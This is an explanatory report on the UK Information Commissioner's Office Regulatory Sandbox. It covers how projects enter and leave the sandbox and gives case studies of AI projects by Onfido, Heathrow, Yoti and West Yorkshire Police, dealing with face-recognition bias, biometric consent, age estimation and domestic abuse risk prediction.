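# The UK Information Commissioner's Office Regulatory Sandbox and its AI projects

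## How a project enters, works through and leaves the sandbox

The Regulatory Sandbox is a free service of the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law in the United Kingdom. ICO staff work for a limited time with an organisation developing a product that uses personal data in a new way, and together they try to settle how the law applies before the product reaches the public. Other regulators also run sandboxes in their own fields. The ICO opened this one in 2019 and by mid-2026 had accepted 35 participants, among them an airport, three police forces, charities, start-ups and Meta. Many brought AI systems, such as face recognition, chatbots and software that predicts falls or violence. Participants remain subject to all of data protection law. Most projects end with an exit report on what the ICO examined and concluded.

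The regulator changed in 2026. John Edwards, the Information Commissioner, stepped back at the end of February during a workplace investigation. The investigation found a case to answer, and the ICO (2026) confirmed his resignation on 19 June. On 30 September a new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Its board collectively holds all the powers that the law had previously given to the commissioner personally. The regulator's role and powers stay the same, according to the culture department's announcement, *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (DCMS, 2026), which named Paul Arnold as interim chief executive while the search for a chair continued. The barrister Karon Monaghan is reviewing the new body's culture and governance and should report in early 2027, according to *Independent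 review of culture at the Information Commission launched* (DCMS, 2026). The sandbox's pages and the press still use the old name, as Stan (2026) did in October in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

### The legal terms

Much of the work in the sandbox involves applying a few legal terms to products that fit them awkwardly. For example, a hospital might want software to pick out urgent chest scans. The scans are personal data because each relates to an identifiable patient, so the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR) and the Data Protection Act 2018 govern their use. The hospital is the controller because it decides why and how to use the scans. A cloud company that runs the software on the hospital's instructions is a processor. If the developer keeps some scans to improve its own model, it becomes a controller for that part of the work because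 it is using them for its own purpose.

Two organisations can also be joint controllers. According to the ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Insights Report 2024*, they can have different purposes if those purposes complement each other and neither organisation could carry out the processing alone. Because the roles can change from one step to the next, sandbox staff ask participants to break a project into small activities and assign the roles for each.

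A controller needs a lawful basis under Article 6 of the UK GDPR for every use of personal data. A public hospital that reads scans to treat patients can rely on its public task, but a company that trains a commercial model on the same scans would need another basis, such as consent. Because the scans reveal information about health, they are also special category data, the legal term for sensitive information such as health, ethnic origin and biometrics used to identify someone. Using this data requires a further legal condition as well as a lawful basis. A chatbot can collect special category data without asking for it if a user types in a diagnosis.

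When new technology is likely to put people at high risk, the controller must write a data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which analyses the risks and explains how the controller will reduce them. The DPIA for the scan reader might list the risk that the model misses more tumours in groups under-represented in its training data. Privacy-enhancing technologies can reduce risks by allowing organisations to analyse data while revealing less about individuals. For example, several hospitals could each train the model on their own servers and pool only the resulting parameters, so that no scan leaves its hospital.

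### The first ten participants

The idea came from finance, where the UK regulator, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), opened a sandbox in 2016 that let companies try products on real customers under supervision. The FCA can waive or modify some of its own rules for a test. The ICO has no such power over data protection law, so it could offer only advice and some restraint in enforcement.

The ICO called for views on the sandbox in autumn 2018 and published a discussion paper the following January. At that point, according to its blog (2019), it still aimed to open the sandbox in late April. One doubt was whether companies would find it worthwhile to take part. CIPL's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Data Protection* (2019), a white paper from a think tank within the law firm Hunton Andrews Kurth, acknowledged that participation would require considerable time and resources, but predicted that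 the benefits would outweigh this.

Applications opened on 29 March 2019 and closed on 24 May, according to Inside Global Tech's *ICO opens beta phase of privacy regulatory sandbox* (2019). Applicants had to show that their product used personal data innovatively, would demonstrably benefit the public, and raised a hard legal question, which the ICO called a "grey area" of the law. The ICO counted 64 submissions in May 2019, though its later *Regulatory Sandbox beta review* (2021) gives 65. In July 2019 it named the ten successful applicants, roughly one in six or seven of those who applied.

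| Participant | Project | Left, or exit report out, by |
|---|---|---|
| Jisc | Code of practice for universities that use student activity data to guide support | July 2020 |
| Heathrow Airport | Face recognition at check-in, bag drop and boarding | July 2020 |
| Onfido | Bias in machine learning models that verify identity | November 2020 |
| FutureFlow | Tracing financial crime across institutions | November 2020 |
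| NHS Digital | Central system for patients' consent to further uses of health data | December 2020 |
| Novartis | Voice technology in patient care | February 2021 |
| Greater London Authority | Combining health, social and crime data to reduce violence | February 2021 |
| Ministry of Housing, Communities and Local Government | Matching data on private renting in Blackpool | March 2021 |
| Tonic Analytics | Data analytics for road safety and crime | March 2021 |
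| TrustElevate | Parental consent and age checks for under-16s | No exit report |

The ICO had planned for all ten participants to leave by September 2020. The pandemic began six months in, and nine left between June 2020 and March 2021. The ICO does not name the tenth in its account of the exits, but its lists of departures in 2020 and 2021 and its *News about the Sandbox* together cover every participant except TrustElevate. It is unclear why that project dropped out.

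### What the ICO changed afterwards

The pandemic explains the delays, but other problems came from the sandbox's design. The ICO had kept its areas of interest broad so as not to limit demand, and it required every applicant to submit a full application in a single window. More than fifty organisations completed one and were rejected. The ten that succeeded formed a cohort with one planned end date, regardless of how developed their products were.

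After the first phase, the ICO moved to a "roll on roll off" model, in which it admits an organisation when the project fits the ICO's priorities and staff are available. It also added an expression of interest before the formal application to identify poor matches early. The review does not discuss the case against cohorts at length, but rolling entry has clear advantages. A project that is not ready in March can join in September, for example, and one that overruns does not delay a whole group.

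Staff had also spent much of their time on elementary points. Some participants could not tell whether they were controllers or processors, particularly in long supply chains. Some confused risks to their own organisation with risks to the people whose data they held, which are the risks a DPIA assesses. Several believed that encrypting or hashing personal data (turning it into a scrambled code) made it anonymous. The data is still personal, and the UK GDPR still applies, if the organisation keeps the key or someone could identify people by combining the data with another dataset. The ICO now includes these subjects in sandbox plans or clears them up before entry, and says this leaves more room for novel questions. It also observed that the participants most candid about their difficulties seemed to learn the most.

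The narrower focus has changed several times since. When the sandbox reopened in August 2020, the ICO asked for projects on children's privacy and on data sharing. In July 2021 it added innovative technologies, such as privacy-enhancing technologies and distributed ledgers (shared records such as blockchains). From autumn 2023 the focus areas were emerging technologies, biometrics and "exceptional innovations". None of these areas is AI as such, so AI projects have entered under whichever one fitted, as Yoti's age estimation did because it concerned children. The ICO's *Our key areas of focus for the Regulatory Sandbox* now lists particular emerging technologies, including quantum sensing, and the ICO accepts projects that use them in any sector. An organisation whose project uses none of them can still apply under exceptional innovations if it has evidence that the project is likely to be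 transformative.

### Applying

Applicants now begin by submitting an expression of interest form. The ICO asks them to highlight anything commercially sensitive on it, because freedom of information law covers what they submit. Staff then screen the forms against the current areas of focus and invite promising applicants to an engagement call. The call is a first scoping of the project, covering how it would benefit the public and which points of law the organisation wants help with. Applicants can get the application form only after a successful call.

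The ICO scores the full application on its fit with the areas of focus, on innovation and on public benefit. It automatically declines an application that gets the lowest score, 1, for innovation or benefit. Using new knowledge to improve an existing service can count as innovation. Benefit has breadth (how many people gain) and depth (how much each gains), and a large gain for a few counts as much as a small gain for many, according to the ICO's *Assessing applications to the Sandbox*. Back-office software can pass if the applicant can show how the savings reach the public.

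The published scoring criteria no longer include whether a project raises a hard legal question, but this still matters. The ICO's *Regulatory Sandbox Final Report* (2026) on the Cancer Awareness Trust still describes the sandbox as a service for organisations in challenging areas of data protection, and the engagement call focuses on what those challenges are.

The ICO may also reject or delay a good project because of timing or capacity. It considers whether it has the staff and expertise, and whether the applicant's proposed plan is workable. Under the ICO's *Sandbox terms and conditions*, the product must not yet have launched, or must involve processing that the organisation expects to scale up significantly. An AI company with a product already on general sale and no plans to expand it is therefore ineligible. During the sandbox, the participant may use personal data only for a pilot,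 internal development, testing or demonstration, and must tell the ICO in advance about any pilot or test that uses personal data.

### The plan and the work

A successful applicant signs the terms and gets a dedicated contact at the ICO. The ICO may ask for a self-assessment checklist to gauge how much the organisation already knows before the two hold a planning meeting. They have four weeks from that meeting to finish the sandbox plan, according to the ICO's *What will happen if our application to the Sandbox is successful?*. Even after selection, either side can withdraw if they cannot agree on a feasible plan.

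The plan lists the objectives and the tasks for reaching them. It may also set the limits of any test, the measures of success, the milestones and the end date. Where a trial involves members of the public, the ICO can demand safeguards, sometimes including arrangements to compensate people for losses. Every plan must include an exit plan, which the ICO approves, for shutting the project down at any point with the least harm to the people whose data it uses. For an AI pilot, the exit plan might cover what happens to the live data and who takes over the decisions the system was supporting.

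Most of the tasks are meetings and documents. Workshops between participants and ICO specialists and close examination of the lawful basis both worked well in the first phase and became regular features of later plans. Staff go through data maps and step-by-step descriptions of the processing to work out who is responsible for what. They comment on successive drafts of the DPIA, question the participant about risks it has overlooked and suggest ways to reduce them. Review meetings cover progress against the plan. The participant must send papers before each workshop, and failing twice to do so on time or to a reasonable standard may count as a material breach of the terms.

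The sandbox does not provide a computing environment; according to the ICO's *The Guide to the Sandbox*, participants bring their own. Under the terms, the ICO's feedback does not count as an audit. It is based on what the participant chooses to share, and the ICO does not undertake to find every risk. This is a limitation for AI projects because whether a model's use is fair can depend heavily on how accurate it is and for whom, and the developer normally holds that evidence. Participants may decline to follow the advice, but if they break the law as a result, the ICO can consider using its powers.

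### What regulatory comfort covers

The ICO gives one kind of assurance on entry and may give another on exit, as Inside Global Tech noted when the scheme opened.

On entry the participant receives "comfort from enforcement". It covers inadvertent breaches of data protection law that occur during the sandbox period, in developing or testing the product named in the application. Such a breach will not lead to enforcement straight away: the ICO will first talk to the participant to establish the facts, and only then decide. The ICO expects action to be unlikely where the participant:

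- tried to identify the risks and reduce them;
- reported any actual or potential breach immediately;
- acted on the steers it had received;
- stopped the processing in question; and
- dealt with the ICO's concerns promptly and satisfactorily.

The ICO promises only that enforcement is unlikely. The duty to stop the processing could be expensive in an AI trial, since it may mean switching the system off. The comfort does not cover deliberate breaches, bind courts or other regulators, or remove the rights of customers and others. The ICO can also revise its advice if the facts, the law or its policy change.

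Participants' ordinary duties continue during the sandbox. They must still notify the ICO of a reportable data breach within 72 hours, according to its *During the Sandbox*. Sandbox staff do not look for problems in the rest of the organisation, but if they come across a reportable breach there, they will tell the participant to report it in the usual way. When considering enforcement after exit, the ICO would count a participant's earlier cooperation in its favour, but evidence that the participant had withheld something material would count against it.

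When a participant leaves the sandbox, the ICO may add a statement of regulatory comfort if both agree to one and it is appropriate. These statements are cautious. In FutureFlow's case, the ICO thought it likely, based on the information it had seen and only for the platform it had considered, that the company was processing transaction data securely and lawfully. The review that reports this opinion also states that prospective partners can proceed in the confidence that FutureFlow's operating model complies, which is a much stronger claim. Under the sandbox terms, participants themselves may not call a product "ICO-approved" or suggest that taking part proves compliance.

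### Leaving, early or late

When a project reaches its planned end, the participant and the ICO hold a final meeting, and the ICO drafts the exit report. The Cancer Awareness Trust report has a typical structure, with an introduction, a description of the product, the main data protection considerations and an ending statement. The participant can comment on the draft, but the ICO decides what goes in and when to publish. The ICO also controls publicity before publication. Each participant must agree to let the ICO name it, and may not tell outsiders, including customers, that it is in the sandbox without the ICO's written consent.

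Either side can end the arrangement early with two weeks' written notice. The ICO can end it immediately if there is a conflict of interest, or if the participant commits a material or repeated breach of the plan or terms and cannot fix it or fails to do so within 15 days. The ICO can also end it immediately if the participant acts against the public interest or in a way likely to bring the ICO into disrepute, which includes knowingly withholding information. It can suspend a participant that does not cooperate, and can suspend or remove one whose project has harmful or unexpected consequences for the people whose data is involved.

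The published maximum stay is 12 months, and the ICO says it welcomes engagements as short as eight weeks. But all six projects that left between May 2025 and March 2026 had stayed for more than a year, based on the entry dates in the ICO's *Latest news* and its lists of departures for 2025 and 2026. Kestrix, which analyses thermal images of buildings, had the shortest stay at 13 months, while the Cancer Awareness Trust stayed for 23. Some of that time may have been spent finishing the report. The terms allow the ICO to grant extensions, so these stays broke no rules, but a start-up planning a launch around the 12-month limit should allow extra time.

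### Who has taken part, and who should apply

The sandbox has had 35 participants, counting a consortium as one. These were the first ten, 14 in the second phase and 11 since November 2023. By mid-2026, 29 had left and five were still inside, while TrustElevate was in neither group. The ICO's *Objective 2*, a chapter of its 2025/26 annual report, gives the looser figure of "more than 25 organisations". The sandbox has taken few participants in seven years because the ICO gives each one its own plan and a dedicated contact.

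Two of the five current participants describe their projects as AI projects. Zebbingo joined in February 2026 with "Exploring Child-Centred AI by Design". Tribela, which joined in September 2025, is building an AI-moderated social network for young people and wants guidance on moderation, age estimation and identity checks, according to the ICO's *Current projects*. IDUN Technologies also belongs in this group. Its entry does not mention AI, but its software interprets the brain's electrical activity, recorded by its earbuds, as cognitive states such as focus or fatigue. The other two participants are Animorph, which makes an augmented reality app for people with dementia, and the Metropolitan Police, which is studying the use of genetic genealogy in investigations.

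The sandbox will be more than most developers need. The ICO's Innovation Advice service gives quick answers to specific questions, and would suit a company that only wants to know whether fine-tuning a model on clients' emails makes it a controller. The Innovation Hub works with programmes that other bodies run, so a start-up is more likely to encounter it through one of those than by applying with its own product. The sandbox makes sense when the legal questions depend on one another and on design choices that are still open. In a January 2026 letter, the ICO (2026) reported new funding to study improvements to the sandbox and options for a version that could suspend some legal requirements. For now, an applicant needs staff who can spend a year or more on workshops and drafts, and must be willing to have the ICO publish a report on the project.

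## Settling the legal duties for face recognition and age estimation

Onfido, Heathrow Airport and Yoti entered the sandbox with products that analyse faces, and all needed to know when a picture of a face becomes special category data, which is subject to stricter rules. According to the ICO's *Biometric data guidance* (2024), an ordinary photograph becomes biometric data when software extracts features from it that could single a person out. Biometric data becomes special category data only if the organisation uses it to identify someone uniquely.

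### Onfido's legal questions

Banks and other businesses hire Onfido to check new customers' identities remotely. The customer photographs an identity document and takes a selfie, and Onfido reports how likely it is that the document is genuine and that both pictures show the same person. The client then decides whether to accept the customer. Onfido suspected that its face recognition worked less well for some ethnic groups, and it entered the sandbox in July 2019 to learn how to measure and reduce that bias lawfully.

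The ICO first considered whether Onfido was a controller or a processor. Onfido is a processor when it checks an identity, because it acts for its client. The ICO thought Onfido was probably a controller when it pools images from many clients to train its model, because it chooses the data and the methods. The ICO held this view even though the clients had agreed to this use and would benefit from a better model.

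As a controller, Onfido needed its own lawful basis for training. The ICO suggested legitimate interests, which an organisation can use if it needs the data for a genuine purpose and the interests of the people concerned do not outweigh that purpose. Onfido had a good argument for needing its clients' images, because few other collections pair selfies with phone pictures of identity documents. But its data protection impact assessment listed two risks. People who later took another Onfido check would be subject to an algorithm trained on their own images, and keeping the images exposed them to theft. Onfido therefore did its research in a secure, separate store, kept no image longer than the client had specified, and let people object.

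The ICO thought Onfido probably did not also need a special category condition for the biometric data in its training set, because it was not using the data to identify anyone. During a live check, the same face data is special category data, and the client needs a condition for using it. Although the training is meant to make software better at identifying people, the ICO's reading seems right on the wording of the law, which refers to the purpose of the processing. Onfido already knew which selfie belonged with which document. The reading does, however, give people's face data less protection in research than in a live check.

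The labels Onfido used to test for bias were different. It grouped people by the country that had issued their document, so someone with a French document counted as French or European. The ICO thought these labels probably revealed racial or ethnic origin, which made them special category data. The labels are crude, since many people with French passports have family origins outside Europe. But the ICO's *What is special category data?*, last updated in April 2024, treats a deliberate inference about ethnicity as special category data however unsure the organisation is that it is correct.

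For the labels, the ICO pointed Onfido to a condition in the Data Protection Act 2018 that covers monitoring equality of opportunity or treatment between groups. The condition has limits:

- Onfido could not use the labels for decisions about a particular person;
- the work could not be likely to cause substantial damage or distress;
- Onfido had to leave out anyone who objected; and
- it needed a short policy document on its compliance measures and how long it would keep the data.

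Onfido could therefore find that its software did badly on Nigerian documents and retrain it, but could not use the label to single out a Nigerian customer for extra checks.

Onfido still had to tell people about the training, which was difficult because most of them never deal with it directly. Even when a bank uses Onfido's screen to capture the pictures, the bank often puts its own branding on it, and Onfido rarely has the customer's email address. Onfido required clients by contract to tell their customers about the training, reminded them in its technical documentation, and displayed a privacy notice on its own website. If someone asked to exercise their rights, Onfido worked out which client had ordered the check and put the person in touch with that client.

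The ICO called this a substantial effort and asked for nothing further, but promised to develop its thinking on privacy notices in AI supply chains. This looks like the weakest part of Onfido's legal position. People are supposed to be able to object under both legitimate interests and the equality condition, but a customer who thinks they have dealt only with their bank has no reason to look for Onfido's privacy notice. The ICO added that businesses using AI suppliers should themselves tell customers that a supplier may use their data to improve its service.

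### What Onfido's experiment found

Onfido's researchers published their results in February 2020, while the company was still in the sandbox, in *Reducing Geographic Performance Differentials for Face Recognition* (Bruveris, Gietema and colleagues, 2020). They used 6.8 million pairs of selfies and document photos. European documents appeared in 61% of the pairs, North and South American ones in 15.1%, Asian ones in 4.7% and African ones in 0.5%. The researchers did not know the country for another 18.3%.

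They started with a model trained on a public collection of face photos. It performed poorly on identity documents, which have holograms and patterns printed over the face and are often worn. The model wrongly rejected more than 20% of genuine pairs when the matching threshold was set to allow one false match in 100,000 comparisons.

The researchers then fine-tuned it on Onfido's own data. At each step the model compared a selfie with the same person's document photo and with a stranger's, or a document photo with two selfies. The model turns each image into a point in a mathematical space, and the training penalised it by

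max(D²(same person) − D²(stranger) + 0.6, 0),

where D is the distance between two points. The penalty disappears once the stranger's picture is far enough away. After this training the model wrongly rejected only 0.6% of genuine pairs.

But the gaps between continents had widened. The fine-tuned model's false acceptance rate, the share of comparisons in which it matches a selfie to someone else's document, was 100 times the overall rate among people with African documents, compared with about 1.5 times among Europeans and among Americans. The researchers blamed the imbalance in the data. African faces made up 14.5% of the public collection but hardly featured in Onfido's, so the model had few examples from which to learn to tell them apart. In a plot of the model's internal space, African faces formed a tight, separate cluster.

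Onfido did not need more African documents to narrow the gap. It changed how often the training drew on the ones it had. One version gave Africa and Asia three times the weight of each other continent. Another adjusted the weights as training went on. At intervals the researchers measured the false acceptance rate (FAR) within each group and calculated

weight = FAR^(log₁₀ 4).

A group with ten times the false acceptance rate of another got four times the weight, and one with a hundred times the rate got sixteen times the weight. Each update blended one-fifth of the new weight with four-fifths of the old to avoid sudden swings.

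The African false acceptance rate was 63 times the European rate before the rebalancing and 2.5 times afterwards. Fixed and adjustable weights worked about equally well for continents. Large differences remained within Asia, where the retrained model made about one false match in 12,600 comparisons overall but one in 2,000 among people with Chinese documents. When the researchers trained the model on one continent at a time, improving its performance on African faces worsened it on Asian faces, and vice versa.

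Rebalancing by country also made the model wrongly reject slightly more genuine pairs. Before the change, it had falsely accepted women about twice as often as men; afterwards both rates were lower, but the gap between them was wider. Onfido did not know the person's gender in 36% of the pairs. It decided against using software to guess, partly to avoid processing more sensitive data. Limiting data use in this way may have made the gender bias harder to correct.

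Onfido made all these measurements itself, and the ICO did not test the model. The ICO assessed whether the research was lawful, and concluded that Onfido had probably complied with the law while "reportedly" reducing the bias significantly. Its report also describes the aim as giving people from all backgrounds access to services, but the big improvement was in false acceptances, which expose people to impostors, rather than in false rejections, which can lock customers out of their bank accounts. Bruveris and colleagues cautioned that ethnicity might not explain all of the differences, since cameras and document designs also vary between countries.

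Entrust, an American security company, bought Onfido in 2024. The 2020 figures are for a model that is now more than six years old, so a buyer of identity checks today should ask for newer figures.

### Heathrow and explicit consent

Heathrow wanted departing passengers to prove their identity with their faces. At the time, airline staff checked documents by hand before passengers could use the automated bag drops, which caused queues and left the machines underused. Under the plan, a scanner at the bag drop would ask for consent, photograph the passenger and compare the photo with the one on the passport's chip. A second scanner at the boarding gate would compare the passenger with the data from the bag drop, so they would not have to show the passport again. In 2019 the airport expected the £50 million system to be running by the summer, according to Biometric Update's *Heathrow curb-to-gate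 biometrics said to be world’s biggest single deployment*.

It was unclear who would be responsible for the data. The airlines have the legal duty to verify passengers' identities. But Heathrow helped decide to introduce the system, determined how it would work and would benefit from better use of the terminal, so the ICO thought it was probably a joint controller with each airline. Heathrow also considered sending passengers' pictures to the US border authorities, who would compare them with images from earlier visits. It would do this on the airlines' instructions, so it would probably be a processor. The sandbox plan also included clarifying the technology supplier's role, but the ICO published no finding on that.

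Heathrow first hoped to avoid relying on consent. A 2009 change to immigration law required it to use biometrics in shared departure lounges, to stop international transit passengers swapping boarding passes with people on domestic flights. The ICO advised that this duty did not cover scanning every passenger's face. Consent was therefore the most likely lawful basis, with explicit consent as the special category condition.

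The obvious way to get explicit consent was to show passengers a statement and have them press "yes", but Heathrow worried that this would take too long. It proposed instead that passengers join a clearly signed queue, where they would read on a screen that scanning their boarding pass counted as explicit consent. In December 2019 the ICO recognised that this might conflict with its own guidance, but invited Heathrow to write a test plan and was open to revising the guidance if the method worked. Heathrow sent an outline in late January. On 7 February the ICO replied that the method was still largely inadequate. Heathrow shelved the method on 10 March and left the sandbox the next day.

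As a result, the planned trial with real passengers never took place, so nobody learned whether passengers would have understood the signs or whether pressing "yes" would have slowed them down as much as Heathrow feared. In its account, the ICO links the exit to the feedback it gave on consent, though the collapse in air travel during the pandemic would have made a trial difficult anyway.

The ICO has since ruled out the boarding pass idea. Under its 2024 guidance, an organisation cannot infer explicit consent from what someone does. The person has to agree to a clear statement, in writing or out loud. The ICO also requires a suitable alternative for people who refuse, such as a gym letting members enter a PIN instead of scanning their faces. At an airport the alternative would presumably be a document check by staff. But if airlines cut staffed desks once most passengers were using the scanners,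 those who refused might have to queue for so long that they risked missing their flights, and they would not have a real choice. The ICO concentrated on how to ask for consent and did not resolve this problem in its exit report.

The ICO considered Heathrow on track to begin automating once the airport had settled on a consent process, and encouraged airports and airlines to agree common standards. In late 2022 British Airways began trialling face recognition on some international flights from Heathrow, for passengers who had registered in advance.

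### Yoti and the age of young children

Yoti's software estimates age from a picture of a face. The company wanted to extend it to children aged 6 to 12, so that games and forums meant for children could keep adults out. It joined the sandbox in November 2020 with two partners. Go Bubble, a virtual classroom company, was to collect the training images, and the British Esports Association was to try the software on a new tournament platform. The pandemic prevented both from contributing, so the sandbox project did not include the planned trial on a live children's service.

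Yoti had to find other images for training. It asked adults to upload a picture of their child through a web portal, along with the child's month and year of birth, and to explicitly consent to Yoti training its model on them. It also worked with Be In Touch, a South African organisation with links to schools there, and sent parents a letter and a consent form. The ICO helped Yoti make its consent and privacy notices easier for children to understand, and advised it to update its DPIA to cover the new age group. The ICO gave no advice on collecting images in South Africa.

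In October 2021 Yoti reported an average error of 1.28 years for this age group. A white paper by Yoti (2025) put it at 1.3 years, with an average of 1.1 for girls with the lightest skin and 1.5 for girls with the darkest. An average error of 1.3 years still means that the software misjudges some children by two years or more, which matters at a cut-off such as 13. The error also depends on the pictures used. The company's September 2024 model had an average error of 1.1 years for 18-year-olds when a certification scheme tested it on phone images, but 2.63 years when the US standards institute NIST used visa photos.

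The project's main legal result came from asking whether age estimation uses special category biometric data, a question that was not in the original plan. The ICO had said in an October 2021 opinion that age estimation "may" involve biometric data, and Yoti complained that the ICO had not explained when. If the data were special category, every site using the software would need a further legal condition, such as explicit consent from each visitor.

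The ICO assumed, without deciding, that the data was biometric and considered the purpose of using it. It concluded that Yoti's software sorts people by age without uniquely identifying them, so the data is not special category data. But in its own guidance, the ICO told organisations to meet the special category rules whenever they used biometrics to learn something about a person, make a decision about them or treat them differently, all of which an age check does.

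The ICO therefore rewrote the guidance to classify biometric data as special category data "in many cases" instead of "in the vast majority of cases". Uses such as making decisions about people are still likely to count as unique identification, but an organisation that thinks its own use does not can argue this in its DPIA, with evidence. The legal definition stayed the same, and the new wording is closer to it than the old, which had treated almost any use of biometrics as identification. However, the ICO relied on Yoti's own description of how the software works, and Yoti stood to benefit from the change. The ordinary rules still apply, because even a site that deletes the picture within a second has processed personal data.

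The revised wording was still in the guidance in 2024, but the ICO's *Special category data* pages are now under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The 2024 biometric guidance does not cover systems that sort people by characteristics such as age, and the ICO planned separate guidance on those.

Yoti had carried out more than 850 million age estimation checks across all ages by July 2025. In March 2026 the ICO told social media platforms to stop relying on users to declare their own age, and named facial age estimation among the technologies it expected them to use, according to Biometric Update's *UK ICO wants platforms to go further on age assurance*. DSIT's *Age Assurance Data Access Study* (2026), published the same month, found that access to training and testing data was a leading problem for age assurance tools.

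In March 2026 the Spanish data protection authority fined Yoti €950,000 over another of its products, a digital identity app that compares a user's selfie with a stored template. Yoti argued that this only authenticated users and did not uniquely identify them, but the authority disagreed, according to Biometric Update's *Spain’s AEPD fines Yoti $1.1M for biometric data handling violations*. The ICO would probably have rejected Yoti's argument too, since its 2024 guidance treats one-to-one matching as unique identification. Yoti said it was appealing.

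The fine could affect age estimation even though it does not concern that technology. The Spanish authority also objected that app users consented by default to the use of their biometric data in research and development. Yoti's white paper lists images collected at app sign-up among the training data for its age estimation model.

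## Testing predictions, handling sensitive conversations and limiting shared data

West Yorkshire Police joined the sandbox in January 2024. It was developing the Domestic Abuse Assessment Tool, a machine learning model to predict whether more abuse would follow an incident and how serious it would be. Onfido could tell at once whether its software had matched a face correctly, but the police would have to wait months to learn whether a prediction was right, and by then their own response might have changed what happened.

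### West Yorkshire Police's domestic abuse tool

The force's officers were using DASH, a checklist of questions for the victim, to assess the risk of serious harm. A high-risk grade brings in other agencies to help protect the victim. But *Dashing Hopes?* (Turner, Medina and Brown, 2019) found that officers' predictions based on DASH were little better than random. Reuters' *Exclusive-Britain reassesses 'flawed' domestic abuse risk tool* (2025) describes a later study of 350,000 incidents at an unnamed force, where officers had graded 96.3% of high-risk cases as standard or medium.

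SafeLives, the charity that helped develop the checklist, agrees that it needs rewriting but mainly blames the way police use it. HMICFRS's *PEEL 2025–27*, the police inspectorate's 2026 report on West Yorkshire, gives some support to that criticism of police use. Inspectors found that some of the force's DASH assessments were poor and officers had not always checked the history of the people involved.

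The new tool draws on that history automatically. A member of staff enters details of the victim and suspect, and the software retrieves numerical data about them from the force's crime records. It then predicts one of three outcomes for the next 12 months:

- no further domestic abuse;
- a less serious occurrence, such as criminal damage under £5,000; or
- a more serious one, such as sexual assault, kidnapping or arson endangering life.

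The force decides which offences belong in each group. Officers consider the prediction alongside the checklist and their own experience when they choose an action, such as seeking a protective order.

The Cambridge Centre for Evidence Based Policing built the model from records of 786,632 domestic abuse occurrences between 2010 and 2022, along with other crimes and incidents linked to the same people. It trained the model on about 250,000 cases, using more than 140 predictors, and tested the predictions on another 250,000. Testing on separate cases shows whether the model works beyond its training data. The ICO does not explain what happened to the remaining 287,000 or so occurrences.

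Even a good result on old cases would show only that the model can predict what victims report and police record. Coercive control, for example, is under-recorded. The force has since applied the model to updated data that addresses this gap, changed the threshold for high-harm cases and cut the number of predictors.

### Looking for bias

Because the force uses the data for law enforcement, Part 3 of the Data Protection Act 2018 applies instead of the UK GDPR. Part 3 still requires fairness and limits the data to what is necessary. The force did not give the Cambridge centre information about race, gender or other characteristics protected by equality law. It also removed postcodes, which can act as proxies. If people of one ethnic group live mostly in a few areas, a model can treat them differently even when its data doesn't include their ethnicity.

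The ICO advised the force to look for other proxies by measuring how strongly each predictor correlates with a protected characteristic. It gave 70% or more as an example of a high correlation. It said the force should then check whether the predictor explains some of the difference in outcomes between groups and whether removing it would make the model less accurate.

This check would miss proxies that work in combination. Five predictors that are unrelated to one another, each with a 40% correlation with ethnicity, would together have a correlation of about 89% with it, yet each would pass on its own. The check also requires data on people's characteristics, and the force's data on some of them is incomplete.

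The bias tests compare the tool's errors with those of DASH for each group, where the force has the data. The two most important measures are:

false negative rate = missed cases ÷ all cases where serious harm followed

false positive rate = false alarms ÷ all cases where it did not.

A false negative can leave a victim unprotected. The force called false positives "wasteful", but the ICO pointed out that they can also harm people, since unnecessary police action may restrict someone's freedom of movement or association.

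DASH is a low standard for a fairness test. Suppose officers using it missed 90% of dangerous cases in each of two ethnic groups, while the model missed 40% in one group and 70% in the other. The model would be better for both groups but would create a gap between them. The force should therefore also compare the model's error rates between groups.

The model may be less accurate for small minorities because it has fewer examples to learn from. More data could help, but the ICO thought it "highly unlikely to be appropriate" for the force to collect extra information about minorities, because these groups would then face more police data collection than everyone else. If the tests find discrimination, the force can instead adjust the model after training or change how it learns, much as Onfido did when it reweighted the images it already had.

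The ICO also expects officers to help correct the model's errors, but this may be optimistic. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier (2026), in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse*, found that more skilled officers improved their predictions by using information the questionnaire did not capture, while less skilled officers made theirs worse.

### When officers see the score

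The ICO advised that the software should generate a score only after the responding officer has assessed the risk. Otherwise the officer might adopt the model's answer. The force can use access logs to check whether staff follow this sequence. It should also record when officers disagree with the score, which would help it evaluate both the officers and the model. It should train officers not to trust the score too much or dismiss it without considering it.

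The College of Policing, which sets standards for forces in England and Wales, takes a similar view of AI's role. It does not believe existing models can replace the first risk interview or wholly replace professional judgement, according to a statement published by the NPCC, the police chiefs' council.

The force wanted a supervisor to review any case that the model rated high risk and DASH rated lower. It asked the ICO whether ordering this review could count as an automated decision. At the time, section 49 of the Data Protection Act barred the police from making a "significant decision" about someone by automated processing alone, unless the law required or authorised it. The ICO advised that section 49 would apply to the review only if nobody had a meaningful say in ordering it and it significantly affected someone.

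For example, if a supervisor could raise a case's grade only after this kind of review, the software would determine which cases got that chance. If supervisors already examined every case just as closely, the extra review would probably make no significant difference. The force said all cases went through several similar checks. The ICO accepted that section 49 might therefore not apply, but told the force to map its decisions and check whether the score changed the outcome at any point.

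Inspectors later found that specialist second assessments varied across the force, and that one of its five districts reviewed only high-risk domestic abuse cases. In January 2026 the force introduced second assessments for all domestic abuse cases, which strengthens its argument. But the ICO gave its advice before the new rules on automated decisions under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which are due in 2026. A force building a similar tool now would therefore need to repeat the analysis.

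### Still no published results

Neither the force nor the ICO appears to have published any accuracy figures or trial results. When the exit report came out in October 2025, the force was due to start a six-month trial in Leeds that year and measure accuracy after 12 months. It planned to compare the model with DASH every month to catch serious bias early.

The force had originally planned a shadow pilot, in which a model normally runs in the background while staff work as before. In the live trial, officers can act on the model's predictions, which may make the results hard to interpret. If officers protect a victim whom the model rated high risk and no violence follows, a correct warning may look like a false alarm. Grogger and colleagues had to adjust for this effect when they studied officers' own predictions, which were still poor after the adjustment.

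The force also switched its checklist to DARA, which is designed to make coercive control easier to spot, in March 2026, according to *Recommendations* (2026) from the IOPC, the police complaints watchdog. Showing that the model outperforms DASH would not show that it also outperforms DARA.

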